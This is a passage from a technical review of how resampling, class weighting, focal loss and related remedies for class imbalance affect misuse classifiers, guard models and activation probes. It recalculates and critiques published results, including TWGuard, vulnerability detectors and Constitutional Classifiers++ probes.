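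An and colleagues also trained a small network to predict which of a bank's customers would open a deposit account, with about eight refusals for every acceptance. Over ten runs, the average AUROC was 0.928 with no correction, 0.931 with weights and 0.952 with oversampling. We can't conclude much about misuse classifiers from this, because a batch of 100 almost always contained positives and all three networks used the default optimiser settings, which may have suited some better than others. If each pass covered the whole enlarged dataset, the oversampled network also got about 77% more updates.

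Parkar and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained a network to sort windows of 20 consecutive network flows into harmless traffic and several types of attack. Over three runs, macro-F1 averaged 96.65% with class weights and 94.37% with balanced sampling. A few-shot method based on class prototypes gave 95.43%. They suggest that heavily resampling small, noisy classes does harm, and repeating the same examples could well have that effect. But the rarest attack type has only three windows in the test set. With 15 classes in the full dataset, missing one of those windows in every run would lower macro-F1 by at least 1.3 points, more than half the gap between class weights and balanced sampling.

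The theory explains why resampling can work better than weighting when updates are noisy, but it can also work worse because it repeats examples. A team can combine the two methods to control the number of positives in each batch without changing the base rate that the model learns. For example, if the prevalence is 0.1% and each batch has exactly one positive and 31 negatives, the team would weight the positive by 0.032 and each negative by 1.03. The expected gradient is then the same as without resampling, but the number of positives no longer varies from batch to batch. This removes much of the noise from rare positives, though each positive has no more total influence than before.

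### A test with small batches

Jacovi, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Evaluation and Improvement of Document Set Expansion via Neural Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, tested a sampler that guarantees each batch a minimum number of positives, because large language models limited them to about 20 examples per batch. Their task was to find biomedical abstracts on a narrow topic, such as HIV infections in middle-aged adults. Their sampler, proportional batching, gives each batch the same share of positives as the dataset, with the number of positives rounded up.

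They tried it on fully labelled data and on data where only a few positives were labelled. In the second case, the loss treats unlabelled examples as negatives but corrects for the positives among them.

| Batch size | F1, 15 positives to 85 negatives | F1, 2 labelled positives to 100 unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32.55 | 22.77 |
| 16 | 5.55 | 0.0 |
| 16, with proportional batching | 41.61 | 22.35 |

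Jacovi and colleagues attribute the collapse at batch size 16 to the many batches that contain no labelled positive. That is plausible in the second column, where about 73% of random batches of 16 would have none and the sampler brings F1 back to roughly the level of the large batches. But the sampler also triples the share of labelled positives, from 2% to 6%, so the extra weight on positives may have helped as much as having them in more batches.

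Batches without positives can't explain the first column, since only about 7% of random batches of 16 would lack one at a ratio of 15:85. The sampler also barely changes the mix there, because rounding up gives three positives in 16, or 19%. An F1 of 5.55 is well below the roughly 26 that flagging everything would give, so the network must have flagged very few abstracts. Jacovi and colleagues confirm that the sampler raised recall, but they don't give AUROC for this test. The network may have ranked the abstracts almost as well without the sampler but scored nearly all of them below the threshold.

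The sampler also changes what counts as a pass through the data. Jacovi and colleagues end a pass when the positives run out. With 50 positives, 10,000 unlabelled examples and batches of 20, that happens after 50 batches, which use only 950 of the unlabelled examples. But every validation batch contains both classes, so the validation loss is a more reliable guide to when to stop training.

### TWGuard: one false alarm against five

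Chu and colleagues compared the final TWGuard with a version trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. The counts in brackets are calculated from their published rates.

| | Imbalanced mix | Balanced mix |
|---|---|---|
| Positives in training | 1,168 | 1,168 |
| Negatives in training | 15,099 | 1,168 |
| FPR | 0.2% (1 of 532) | 0.9% (5 of 532) |
| Recall | 94.0% (125 of 133) | 96.2% (128 of 133) |
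| AUPRC | 0.970 | 0.950 |

Chu and colleagues conclude that training on the imbalanced mix helps the model avoid false alarms because that mix is closer to real traffic. An almost fivefold difference in FPR would greatly affect precision. If harmful prompts made up 0.23% of traffic, as in the Taiwanese chat log, precision would be 54% for the model trained on the imbalanced mix and 19% for the one trained on the balanced mix.

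But the difference is only four false alarms. Both models were tested on the same prompts, so only the prompts on which they disagree help show which is better. In the case most favourable to the imbalanced mix, the balanced model repeated the other model's one false alarm and added four. If the two models were equally good, four disagreements would all go the same way one time in eight. The three extra misses favour the balanced model, but they are even weaker evidence.

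AUPRC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a single harmless prompt could account for the gap of 0.02. With 133 positives, one such prompt at the very top of the ranking lowers AUPRC by about 0.03. Chu and colleagues note that the balanced model's precision does dip at the top of the ranking, which they attribute to a few harmless prompts with very high scores.

A test with about 1,700 harmless prompts would have had a good chance of confirming a difference of this size. The team seems to have had enough, since 1,733 were left after it set aside the training data, but it used only 532 so that positives would make up 20% of the test set.

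Even a reliable difference would not show that balancing is harmful, because the balanced set also had nearly 14,000 fewer negatives. If the team trained on it for one pass, as it did for TWGuard, the model got about 73 updates instead of 508. Balancing also shifts the log-odds, here by about 2.6, which alone would produce more false alarms and fewer misses. To separate these effects, the team would have to keep all 15,099 negatives, oversample the positives, and compare the models' recall at the same FPR.

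### Probes with very few positives

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether keeping the extra negatives helps when positives are extremely scarce. They trained probes to detect spam in company emails and dishonest answers that a language model gives under pressure. For each task, they varied the number of positives and used either an equal number of negatives or all the negatives available, 1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data and averaged the results of the five probe designs with the highest AUROC.

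The table shows the effect of keeping all the negatives. The last two rows show how the email probes perform on a new kind of spam, text messages.

| Task | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Email spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
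| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC nearly disappears. This fits the statistical theory, in which extra negatives help less and less once the classifier has enough. But the gain in recall on the honesty task remains, and recall at a low FPR is closer than AUROC to what a misuse team needs.

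The study compares two ways of balancing the classes, because its linear probes used balanced class weights. With one positive and 1,750 negatives, the positive had a weight of about 875 and each negative a weight of 0.5, so the two classes had equal influence. Keeping the negatives and reweighting worked better than discarding negatives, but this doesn't show that a team can ignore imbalance. The listed settings for the attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, include no class weights. These probes had a lower AUROC on the imbalanced data and often reached high recall when trained on balanced data.

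Tyagi and Heimersheim also report that weighting the loss worked better than weighted sampling for their linear probes. This is compatible with An and colleagues' argument, which concerns noisy updates from small batches. The probes came from a standard solver that fits the whole training set at once, so their training had no such noise.

The main results may exaggerate the benefit of more negatives because they use a fixed penalty on large probe weights, while the total loss grows with the number of examples. Going from one negative to 1,750 therefore makes the penalty about 900 times weaker relative to the loss. Tyagi and Heimersheim also ran a version that chose the penalty by cross-validation, but they show its results only as curves.

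The lower recall on text messages is a concern for misuse detection because attackers keep changing their methods. All the extra negatives were company emails, so the probe may have learned more about that company's mail than about spam in general. The tasks were also fairly easy, because the researchers kept only spam examples that the language model itself classified correctly and honesty questions that it could answer correctly.

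### Seven remedies for finding flaws in code

Guo and colleagues compared remedies for class imbalance on a related security task, deciding whether a C function contains a vulnerability. They fine-tuned two language models for code, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, on nine datasets. Three are close to balanced. The other six each come from one software project and have between 8 and 305 secure functions for every vulnerable one.

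Besides random undersampling and oversampling, they tried adding copies of vulnerable functions with the variables renamed, moving the decision threshold, and three changes to the loss:

- Mean false error averages the loss within each class and then adds the two averages.
- Class-balanced loss gives an example a smaller weight the more examples its class has.
- Focal loss reduces the loss on examples that the model already classifies well.

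The table gives the plain average of F1 over the six imbalanced projects, calculated from the published results.

| Remedy | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Undersampling | 14.9 | 18.0 |
| Oversampling | 70.3 | 67.9 |
| Renamed copies | 63.1 | 70.4 |
| Moved threshold | 47.0 | 17.8 |
| Mean false error | 46.3 | 60.1 |
| Class-balanced loss | 40.3 | 48.4 |
| Focal loss | 39.1 | 62.2 |

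Undersampling performs very poorly here because it leaves far too few examples to fine-tune a language model. The Asterisk project has only 56 vulnerable functions, so a balanced training set has at most 56 of each class. After undersampling, neither model found any vulnerabilities in three of the six projects. But on one of the nearly balanced datasets, where undersampling deletes few examples, it raised CodeBERT's F1 from 49.5 to 55.1, slightly more than oversampling did. This result, from Guo and colleagues' own experiments, contradicts their claim that undersampling is the worst remedy whatever the dataset.

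The case for oversampling is much weaker. The published losses imply that the six test sets contain 77 vulnerable functions in total, with between 5 and 33 in each. Each figure also comes from a single training run. With CodeBERT, oversampling raised the number of vulnerable functions found from 37 to 42 and the number of false alarms from 9 to 11. With GraphCodeBERT, the number found rose from 38 to 46, but false alarms rose from 7 to 16. Lowering the classification threshold might have had the same effect as oversampling.

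The weighted losses mostly raised recall and lowered precision. On FFmpeg, the project with the most vulnerable functions in its test set, CodeBERT had a recall of 36% and a precision of 92% without any remedy for imbalance. Mean false error changed these to 73% and 34%, and class-balanced loss to 73% and 39%. Focal loss did well on this project, with a recall of 55% and a precision of 90%, but CodeBERT trained with it found no vulnerable functions in two other projects. Mean false error is meant to give the classes equal influence, as oversampling does, yet its average F1 is lower than oversampling's with both models. An and colleagues' theory would predict a gap in that direction, but single runs on so few positive examples are little support for it.

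The poor result for moving the threshold is probably due to how Guo and colleagues chose the threshold, rather than to the method itself. On a dataset where about half the functions are vulnerable, their threshold gave both models an F1 of zero, while flagging every function would have given about 68. They blame a difference between the validation and test data, but they divided the data at random.

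Some misses were unrelated to the class balance of the training data. CodeBERT missed one vulnerability in the Pidgin project even with four of the remedies. Its type appeared in neither the training nor the validation data, so repeating examples of other types could hardly have helped.

### What balancing does to the scores

van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that resampling damages a model's probabilities without improving its ranking. They simulated medical datasets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients, in which 1%, 10% or 30% had the disease, and fitted logistic regressions with 3 to 24 predictors. They tried undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE, ran each scenario 2,000 times and tested every model on 100,000 new patients.

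None of the three methods raised the median AUROC in any scenario, and undersampling often lowered it, most of all when the disease was rare and the dataset small. All three made the models greatly overestimate the risk. The researchers measured this with the calibration intercept, the amount to add to every log-odds to make the predictions right on average. Most of the damage is the shift in log-odds that follows from changing the class ratio, as a comparison shows:

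| Patients with the disease | Correction expected from the change in class ratio | Median calibration intercept after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

The results were similar for real data on 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. At a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected model had a recall of 31% and an FPR of 4%. Resampling raised recall to around 70% and the FPR to around 25%. Lowering the uncorrected model's threshold to the prevalence of malignancy had about the same effect. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 for all methods.

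These are small regressions with few predictors, and training a guard model differs from training them. But later medical studies had similar results. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) re-evaluated published clinical prediction tasks and found that resampling often made the probabilities worse and did not improve discrimination. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes a study of 1,566 prediction models built from health records, in which random resampling generally didn't raise AUROC and led to overestimated risks. None of the 71 empirical studies the review collected reports a measure of calibration, so any such damage would have gone unnoticed.

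A team can resample the training data and then recalibrate the model. In van den Goorbergh and colleagues' simulations, refitting the intercept on the original data corrected the overestimated probabilities caused by resampling in nearly every scenario. The exception was a regression with 24 predictors fitted to about 25 patients of each class, which often had no stable solution. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues accept recalibration as a fix, but say that resampling is worthwhile only if it improves how well the model ranks cases.

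How well recalibration repairs a resampled model depends on the method. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, for two kinds of tree ensemble on five datasets. At 70 negatives per positive, undersampling raised this error from 0.008 to 0.395. The usual correction for a changed class ratio repaired undersampled models but did not work for SMOTE, because SMOTE changes what the positives look like as well as how many there are. A more flexible recalibration reduced the error by up to 66% and lowered AUROC by only 0.002. Liu's claim that this eliminates the damage seems too strong, because even a 66% reduction in the worst case would leave an error of about 0.13. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* also cites a 2025 simulation study in which recalibration could not always undo the harm.

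A misuse team that sets its threshold by the measured false positive rate can ignore a simple shift in the scores. But in van den Goorbergh and colleagues' study, oversampling and SMOTE also tended to push predicted probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and refitting the intercept doesn't fix that. Correcting it requires positive examples held out of training, which a team with only a few dozen may not be able to spare.

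## Does reweighting the loss help?

A team can change how much a mistake on an example counts in the loss instead of how often the example enters a batch. Class weights have the same expected gradient as balanced sampling and need no change to the data. Most of the evidence on how they affect a trained network comes from theory, image benchmarks and one experiment in which a language model learned to recognise paraphrases. The evidence from misuse detection comes from Lee's simulated sessions, StepGuard and Anthropic's probes.

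### Weights, focal loss and logit adjustment

Inverse-frequency weighting multiplies the loss on each example of class k by

w_k = N / (K·n_k)

where N is the number of examples, K the number of classes and n_k the size of class k. Every class then has the same total weight. *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (2026) uses this formula to fine-tune language models that detect polarisation, and credits it to King and Zeng. King and Zeng's own weights have the same form but a different target: they restore the true prevalence, whereas these set it to one half.

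In the earlier example of 1,000 positives and 999,000 negatives, the weights are 500 and 0.5. Some teams temper this gap. Lee takes the square root of each weight, which gives 22 and 0.7. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026), which faces a class ratio of 225:1, uses weights based on an "effective number" of examples:

w_k = (1 − β) / (1 − β^(n_k)), with β = 0.9995

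This weight is close to 1/n_k for a small class, but it levels off as the class grows, as if no class could have more than 2,000 examples. In the set above, a positive would count only 2.5 times as much as a negative.

Focal loss depends on how well the model already classifies an example. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed it for programs that check about 100,000 places in a photograph, only a few of which contain an object. If p_t is the probability that the model gives to the correct label,

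focal loss = −(1 − p_t)^γ · log p_t

With γ = 2, the value that worked best in "Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection", focal loss reduces the loss on an example with p_t = 0.9 to a hundredth of its usual value, while an example the model gets wrong keeps at least a quarter.

Menon and colleagues proposed logit adjustment in 2021. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) describes two forms of it. The first subtracts the logarithm of each class's frequency from that class's raw score after training. With two classes, this shifts every input's log-odds by the same amount, so it can't change the order of the inputs. The second adds the logarithm of the frequency to the raw score during training, before the loss is computed. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a positive's log-odds must then be 6.91 higher to get the same loss as without the adjustment.

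*Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains that both forms are designed to minimize balanced error, which for two classes is the unweighted average of the share of positives missed and the FPR. A misuse team that can accept an FPR of only 0.1% has a different goal.

The table shows what each method does when a detector gives a score of 0.01 to one harmful prompt and to 999 harmless ones.

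| Loss | One easy negative | One hard positive | All 999 easy negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.010 | 4.6 | 10.0 |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 0.005 | 2,303 | 5.0 |
| Square root of those weights | 0.007 | 103 | 7.1 |
| Effective-number weights | 0.006 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.000001 | 4.5 | 0.001 |
| Logit-adjusted loss | 0.00001 | 11.5 | 0.01 |

Under plain cross-entropy, the easy negatives together have about twice the loss of the positive. Class weights reverse this by increasing the positive's loss, while focal loss reduces the easy negatives' loss to almost nothing.

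The methods also weight hard negatives differently. If the detector gives a chemistry student's question a score of 0.9, class weights halve its loss, as they do for every harmless prompt, but focal loss keeps 81% of it. Such questions cause the false alarms, so focal loss looks better suited to a low FPR, though its results have been mixed. Lin and colleagues used it to train an object detector that beat the best published single models of the time, but when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models to find flaws in code, focal loss had a lower average F1 than plain cross-entropy.

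Focal loss also distorts probabilities. If one example in a thousand is positive, a model that gives every input the same score should settle at 0.1%. With focal loss at γ = 2, it settles at about 7%, so a team that needs accurate probabilities has to recalibrate the scores.

Lin and colleagues also set the initial intercept so that the untrained model gave the positive class a probability of about 0.01 instead of 0.5. This added no computation and made training more stable with both cross-entropy and focal loss, presumably because the model no longer had to learn in its first updates that positives are rare.

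### Why class weights can wear off

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from the unweighted one.

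Networks trained with different weights also tended to label individual images the same way. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison favors the first figure, because each weighting's label is a majority vote over nine runs, which averages out much of the randomness. Even so, the weights seem to have mattered little by the end of training.

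The reason is that a network that classifies all its training examples correctly can still lower its loss by making its scores more extreme. Let m be an example's margin, meaning how far its raw score lies on the correct side of zero. Once m is large, the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−m), and a weight w changes it to

w·e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by 5.5, which is a large change to a margin of 6 but a small one to a margin of 60.

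For example, a classifier with a raw score of ax + b could have two training examples, a negative at x = −1 and a positive at x = 1. If the positive has a weight of 256, the best b under this approximate loss is half of log 256, or 2.8, which puts the boundary at −2.8/a. When a = 3, the boundary is at −0.92, very close to the negative. When a = 30, it is at −0.09, close to the midpoint, where it would be without weights.

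Anything that keeps the classifier's scores small preserves the effect of the loss weights. Early stopping and L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, both do this. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, doesn't limit the size of the scores, and Byrd and Lipton found that it didn't restore the effect. Batch normalisation restored some of it in a residual network, but they couldn't establish why.

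Weights also keep their effect if the model can't separate the classes in the training data. Some training examples then stay on the wrong side of the boundary, and larger scores would increase the loss on them, so the scores stop growing. The weights determine which examples the model misclassifies. But a large network can separate training examples even when the underlying classes overlap. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels, their network fitted the wrong labels too, and the weights still had little effect.

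*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that, for a linear model on separable data, gradient descent approaches the same boundary direction whatever the weights, as long as they are bounded. The distance to that direction shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by log t, where t is the number of updates, and the weights affect only the constant. Going from a thousand updates to a million only halves this bound, so convergence at that rate is extremely slow. For neural networks, the paper proves that the weights don't affect the final margin when regularisation is very weak, though the proof excludes networks with intercept terms.

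They found that reweighting has a lasting effect on data that a linear model can't separate, and they describe this effect as a shift of the intercept. Moving the decision threshold has the same effect, unless the model has the wrong form and the weights also tilt the boundary.

Byrd and Lipton also tested weights as a remedy for imbalance. They deleted some of the images of one class and reduced the weight of the other class by the same factor. Despite the weights, the network still assigned more test images to the common class. Deleting images changes which examples lie near the boundary, and weights can't restore the missing ones. However, the experiment measured only how many images fell on each side of the default threshold, so it doesn't show whether weights changed the ranking, which determines recall at a fixed FPR.

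### Do margin losses do better?

Some losses are designed to leave more room around the rare examples. The best known is LDAM (label-distribution-aware margin), which requires the correct class's score to exceed the others by a set margin. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) gives this margin as inversely proportional to the fourth root of the class's frequency. With 999 negatives per positive, the margin for positives is 5.6 times as wide as the margin for negatives. This could help where the boundary runs too close to the rare examples, as in Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' two-dimensional example.

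Like weights, a fixed margin can lose its effect, because a margin of 5 matters little when scores reach 100. The effect lasts only if something limits the size of the scores. The 2023 paper also objects that LDAM packs examples of the same class closer together without enlarging the region the network assigns to the rare class. That would be a drawback for misuse detection, where new attacks are likely to differ from those in the training set.

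The training form of logit adjustment also acts as a margin, and *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) places it in both categories. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) points out that a rare example gets a larger gradient than a common one with the same raw score. A two-class detector may not benefit, though, because the loss subtracts 6.91 from every log-odds and a trainable intercept can rise by 6.91 to cancel it. Unless the team penalises the intercept, training is then identical to ordinary cross-entropy that starts from a low intercept, much like Lin and colleagues' initialisation, and it produces the same final ranking.

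Logit adjustment, like other corrections for prevalence, assumes that each class looks the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) considers this unrealistic for rare classes, because a few examples can't represent the whole class.

Combining remedies can correct the same imbalance twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tested this on CIFAR-100 at a class ratio of 100:1. Adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4%, but lowered it on the most common classes from 62.4% to 48.7%. Overall accuracy fell from 47.2% to 45.0%. A team that balances the batches for a misuse classifier and then adjusts for the original class ratio would get more false alarms for the same reason.

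### What happens in fine-tuned language models?

Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The effect of the weights faded here too, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs the model labelled as paraphrases took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four passes. They also left out weight decay, a standard form of regularisation when fine-tuning BERT, which would probably have preserved more of the effect.

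Guard models probably stop training long before their class weights lose their effect. Chu and colleagues trained TWGuard for roughly one pass over the data, and the code-detection models trained for at most three. In the only direct test of class weights on a guard model, StepGuard's weights raised F1 by 0.2 to 1.4 points, which could be chance. So weights can still affect a guard model, but there is little evidence that they help.

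Activation probes are more prone to the problem. A linear probe often has more inputs than training examples, so it can usually separate the training data perfectly, and the effect of its class weights then depends on the L2 penalty. Two teams could use the same weights with different penalties and get quite different detectors. Byrd and Lipton found this odd and asked how anyone should choose a penalty to get the right class balance. A probe team can avoid the question by tuning the weights and penalty together, using recall at a fixed false positive rate on held-out data.

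Weights may be more useful for balancing several kinds of harm within one model. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) fine-tunes models with nine outputs, one for each targeted demographic category, and gives the positive examples for each output their own weight. A guard model with a separate output for each kind of harm could use the same method to keep hate speech from outweighing requests about weapons in the loss.

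On image benchmarks, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues matched the best specialised methods for class imbalance without a special loss. They tuned ordinary settings, including the optimiser, data augmentation and label smoothing, which replaces labels of 0 and 1 with slightly less extreme values. A fair test of any reweighting method would therefore compare it with a baseline tuned just as much.

### Lee's recipe gives attacks less weight

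To weight the loss for his session detector, Lee started with the inverse frequency of each of nine classes, one benign and eight types of attack. He took the square roots of these weights because the rarest class would otherwise dominate the updates. He then raised the benign weight to match the largest attack weight, because a detector that hardly learns from benign sessions would flag anything unusual.

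His paper illustrates the weights with a million sessions, of which 15,000, or 1.5%, are attacks. Multiplying each weight by the number of sessions in its class gives the share of the total weight that goes to attacks. The row for square roots alone was calculated for this report.

| Weights | Benign session | Bot-farm session | Data-extraction session | Attacks' share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
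| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5% |
| Inverse frequency | 0.11 | 27.1 | 158.7 | 89% |
| Square root only | 0.34 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 25% |
| Inverse frequency, benign raised | 158.7 | 27.1 | 158.7 | 0.6% |
| Both changes (Lee's recipe) | 12.6 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 0.9% |

Inverse-frequency weighting gives each of the nine classes a ninth of the total weight, so attacks get eight ninths. Raising the benign weight reverses this, because each of the 985,000 benign sessions then counts as much as a session of the rarest attack. In the final recipe, attacks have a smaller share of the total weight than they would without reweighting. A bot-farm session, for example, counts only 41% as much as a benign one.

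The recipe does rebalance the attack types against one another. Bot-farm sessions outnumber data-extraction sessions by 5.9 to 1, and the weights reduce this ratio to 2.4 to 1. That may help the detector tell rare attacks from common ones. But Lee presents the weights as a way to stop the model from ignoring rare classes, and the benign class, which is the most likely to cause that problem, gains weight relative to most attacks.

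Lee writes that raising the benign weight works well empirically, but he reports results for only one recipe, with no unweighted run and no version that leaves out one of the steps. His results therefore don't show that the weights caused the near-perfect ranking against the true labels, and an unweighted detector might do as well or better. Since his dataset is public, someone could check this without much effort.

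The weights may also weaken the regularisation. The tree-building software compares sums of weighted examples with fixed penalties and minimum sizes. The average weight is about 12.5, and multiplying nearly all the data by that much makes those settings less restrictive unless Lee adjusted them. A comparison with an unweighted run would have to keep the average weight the same, or it would test two changes at once.

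### Large weights amplify wrong labels

Lee's main argument against full inverse-frequency weights is that they also multiply the errors in his operational labels.

Large positive weights give harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful more influence than attacks mislabelled as harmless. In the earlier set of 1,000 positives and 999,000 negatives, if a harmless prompt is mislabelled as harmful and the detector correctly scores it 0.01, inverse-frequency weights make this one error influence the model as much as about 99,000 correctly labelled negatives with the same score. Without weights, it would equal 99. An attack mislabelled as harmless has a weight of only 0.5.

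The damage this does depends on whether the model can distinguish the mislabelled examples from similar ones. If 50 out of 50,000 similar chemistry questions are mislabelled as harmful, a model that can't tell them apart gives them all a score of about 0.1% without weights and 50% with them. The odds for real attacks rise by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same and a higher threshold solves the problem. But if the model can isolate those 50 questions, large weights strongly push training towards memorising them, and new questions that happen to resemble them become false alarms.

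The AUROC of Lee's detector suggested that about 30% of the positives in his test set were harmless. If the same was true of his training set, inverse-frequency weights would put about 27% of the total weight on sessions wrongly labelled as attacks, compared with 0.45% without weights.

Focal loss has a similar weakness, because mislabeled examples and hard examples both produce a high loss. Lin and colleagues describe their loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of examples with large errors. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 examples labeled positive are real positives and score 0.9, while the other 100 are mislabeled and score 0.01. The mislabeled examples account for 83% of the loss from these 1,000 examples under cross-entropy and 99.8% under focal loss.

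Focal loss also amplifies the effect of missed attacks on training. If a detector gives a high score to an attack that no analyst has confirmed, the "benign" label makes that attack a hard negative, and training pushes its score down. A team with labels like Lee's should therefore check its high-scoring "benign" sessions before using focal loss.

### One label for a whole conversation

Training Anthropic's probes involves a related imbalance within a single conversation. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a score after each token so that it can stop a reply partway through. But its training labels apply to the whole exchange between user and assistant, and a harmful exchange may contain only a short harmful passage.

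Ordinary training would label every token in a harmful exchange "harmful", including those in an innocent opening. If the same opening appears equally often in harmful and harmless exchanges, cross-entropy pushes the probe's score for it towards 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. They first averaged the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that a single odd token couldn't cause a flag. They then weighted the loss at each position t by

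w_t = exp(z_t/τ) / Σ exp(z_s/τ)

where z_t is the averaged raw score and the sum runs over all scored positions s in the exchange. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. A very large τ weights all positions equally, while a τ close to zero leaves only the highest-scoring position. They used τ = 1.

For example, in an exchange with 1,000 scored positions, the probe might give 900 a raw score of −5 (almost certainly harmless) and the other 100 a raw score of 3 (probably harmful). The 900 low-scoring positions would together get only 0.3% of the weight.

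| Label of the exchange | Average loss, equal weights | Average loss, weighted by score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.5 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.31 | 3.0 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has found the harmful passage, and the weighted loss barely penalises it for scoring the rest as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the same scores are a false alarm, and the weighted loss is about ten times the ordinary loss. This suits a detector that runs throughout a reply, because one confident false alarm is enough to block everything after it. The weights always add up to 1, so the loss is still large when the probe misses a harmful exchange completely.

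The weights here depend on the probe's own scores, so they address the shortage of harmful tokens within an exchange but not a shortage of harmful exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues applied the weights to the losses. McKenzie and colleagues used a similar idea in their probes, but weighted the scores to produce one prediction per conversation.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the changes by training probes with both, with each one alone, and with neither. They compared the probes on about 7,000 exchanges that human testers had produced, setting each probe's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The paper's charts show that each change helped by itself, that the combination worked best, and that it also beat two alternatives based on the highest score so far in the exchange.

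Because every probe had the same refusal rate on WildChat, the improvement can't come from a shift in the threshold. This is better evidence than most comparisons of class weights, which report F1 or accuracy at a default cut-off, but it covers only one kind of harm and one company's model. The finished probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the fine-tuned classifiers did, even though all of them refused the same share of WildChat.

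## Can a memory of earlier batches supply the missing examples?

Contrastive and triplet losses compare the examples within a batch, so a classifier trained with them learns little or nothing about misuse from a batch with no harmful example. Gradient accumulation barely helps. A cross-batch memory keeps examples from earlier batches, or the vectors the network computed for them, so that the loss can compare the current batch with those as well. Nearly all the evidence comes from image benchmarks, and the rest comes from one study of network attacks. None of these studies tests a memory on harmful prompts or any other misuse of language models.

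### How a cross-batch memory works

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Batch Memory for Embedding Learning*, built a memory for image search. A network called the encoder turns each photograph into a vector, its representation, and photographs of the same product should get similar vectors. After 1,000 ordinary updates, the program fills the memory with representations of random training images. Each later update has five steps:

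1. Encode the current batch.
2. Add its representations and labels to the memory.
3. Drop the oldest ones.
4. Compare each image in the batch with everything in the memory, and compute the loss from those pairs.
5. Update the encoder, treating the stored representations as constants.

On a benchmark with 59,551 training photographs of products, the memory raised the share of searches with a correct top result from 64.0% to 77.8%. Batches of 16 with a memory reached 78.2%, compared with 71.7% for batches of 256 without one. Storing the whole training set took only 0.2 GB and lengthened training from 2.1 to 3.2 hours.

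Most of that gain probably comes from difficult comparisons between different products. The memory supplied about 1,000 useful pairs per update, while a batch alone supplied fewer than ten. With more than 11,000 products, almost every stored image shows a different product from the one in the batch. A misuse detector is instead short of misuse examples, and a memory would add few of them because almost every stored example would be harmless. Wang and colleagues also found that the memory worked equally well with randomly drawn batches. This result is closer to the misuse problem, because a small random batch rarely contains two photographs of the same product.

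### What the queue holds when harm is rare

With batches of 32, a queue of 8,192 examples holds the last 256 batches. The table shows how many of those examples would be harmful, and how long a separate memory for harmful examples would take to fill.

| Prevalence | Harmful examples in a queue of 8,192 | Batches needed to collect 64 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 2,000 |
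| 0.01% | 0.8 | 20,000 |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, the queue lets the program compare the 32 harmless prompts in a typical batch with about eight harmful ones, forming about 260 pairs. The loss is then defined for nearly every batch.

The pairs contain less information than their number suggests, since they reuse the same eight harmful prompts. The stored vectors are also constants, so an all-harmless batch trains the encoder only through its harmless prompts, pushing their vectors away from the old positions of the harmful ones. Comparing two harmful prompts still requires one of them to be in the current batch. That happens in 3.2% of batches, far more often than the one in 2,000 that contains two.

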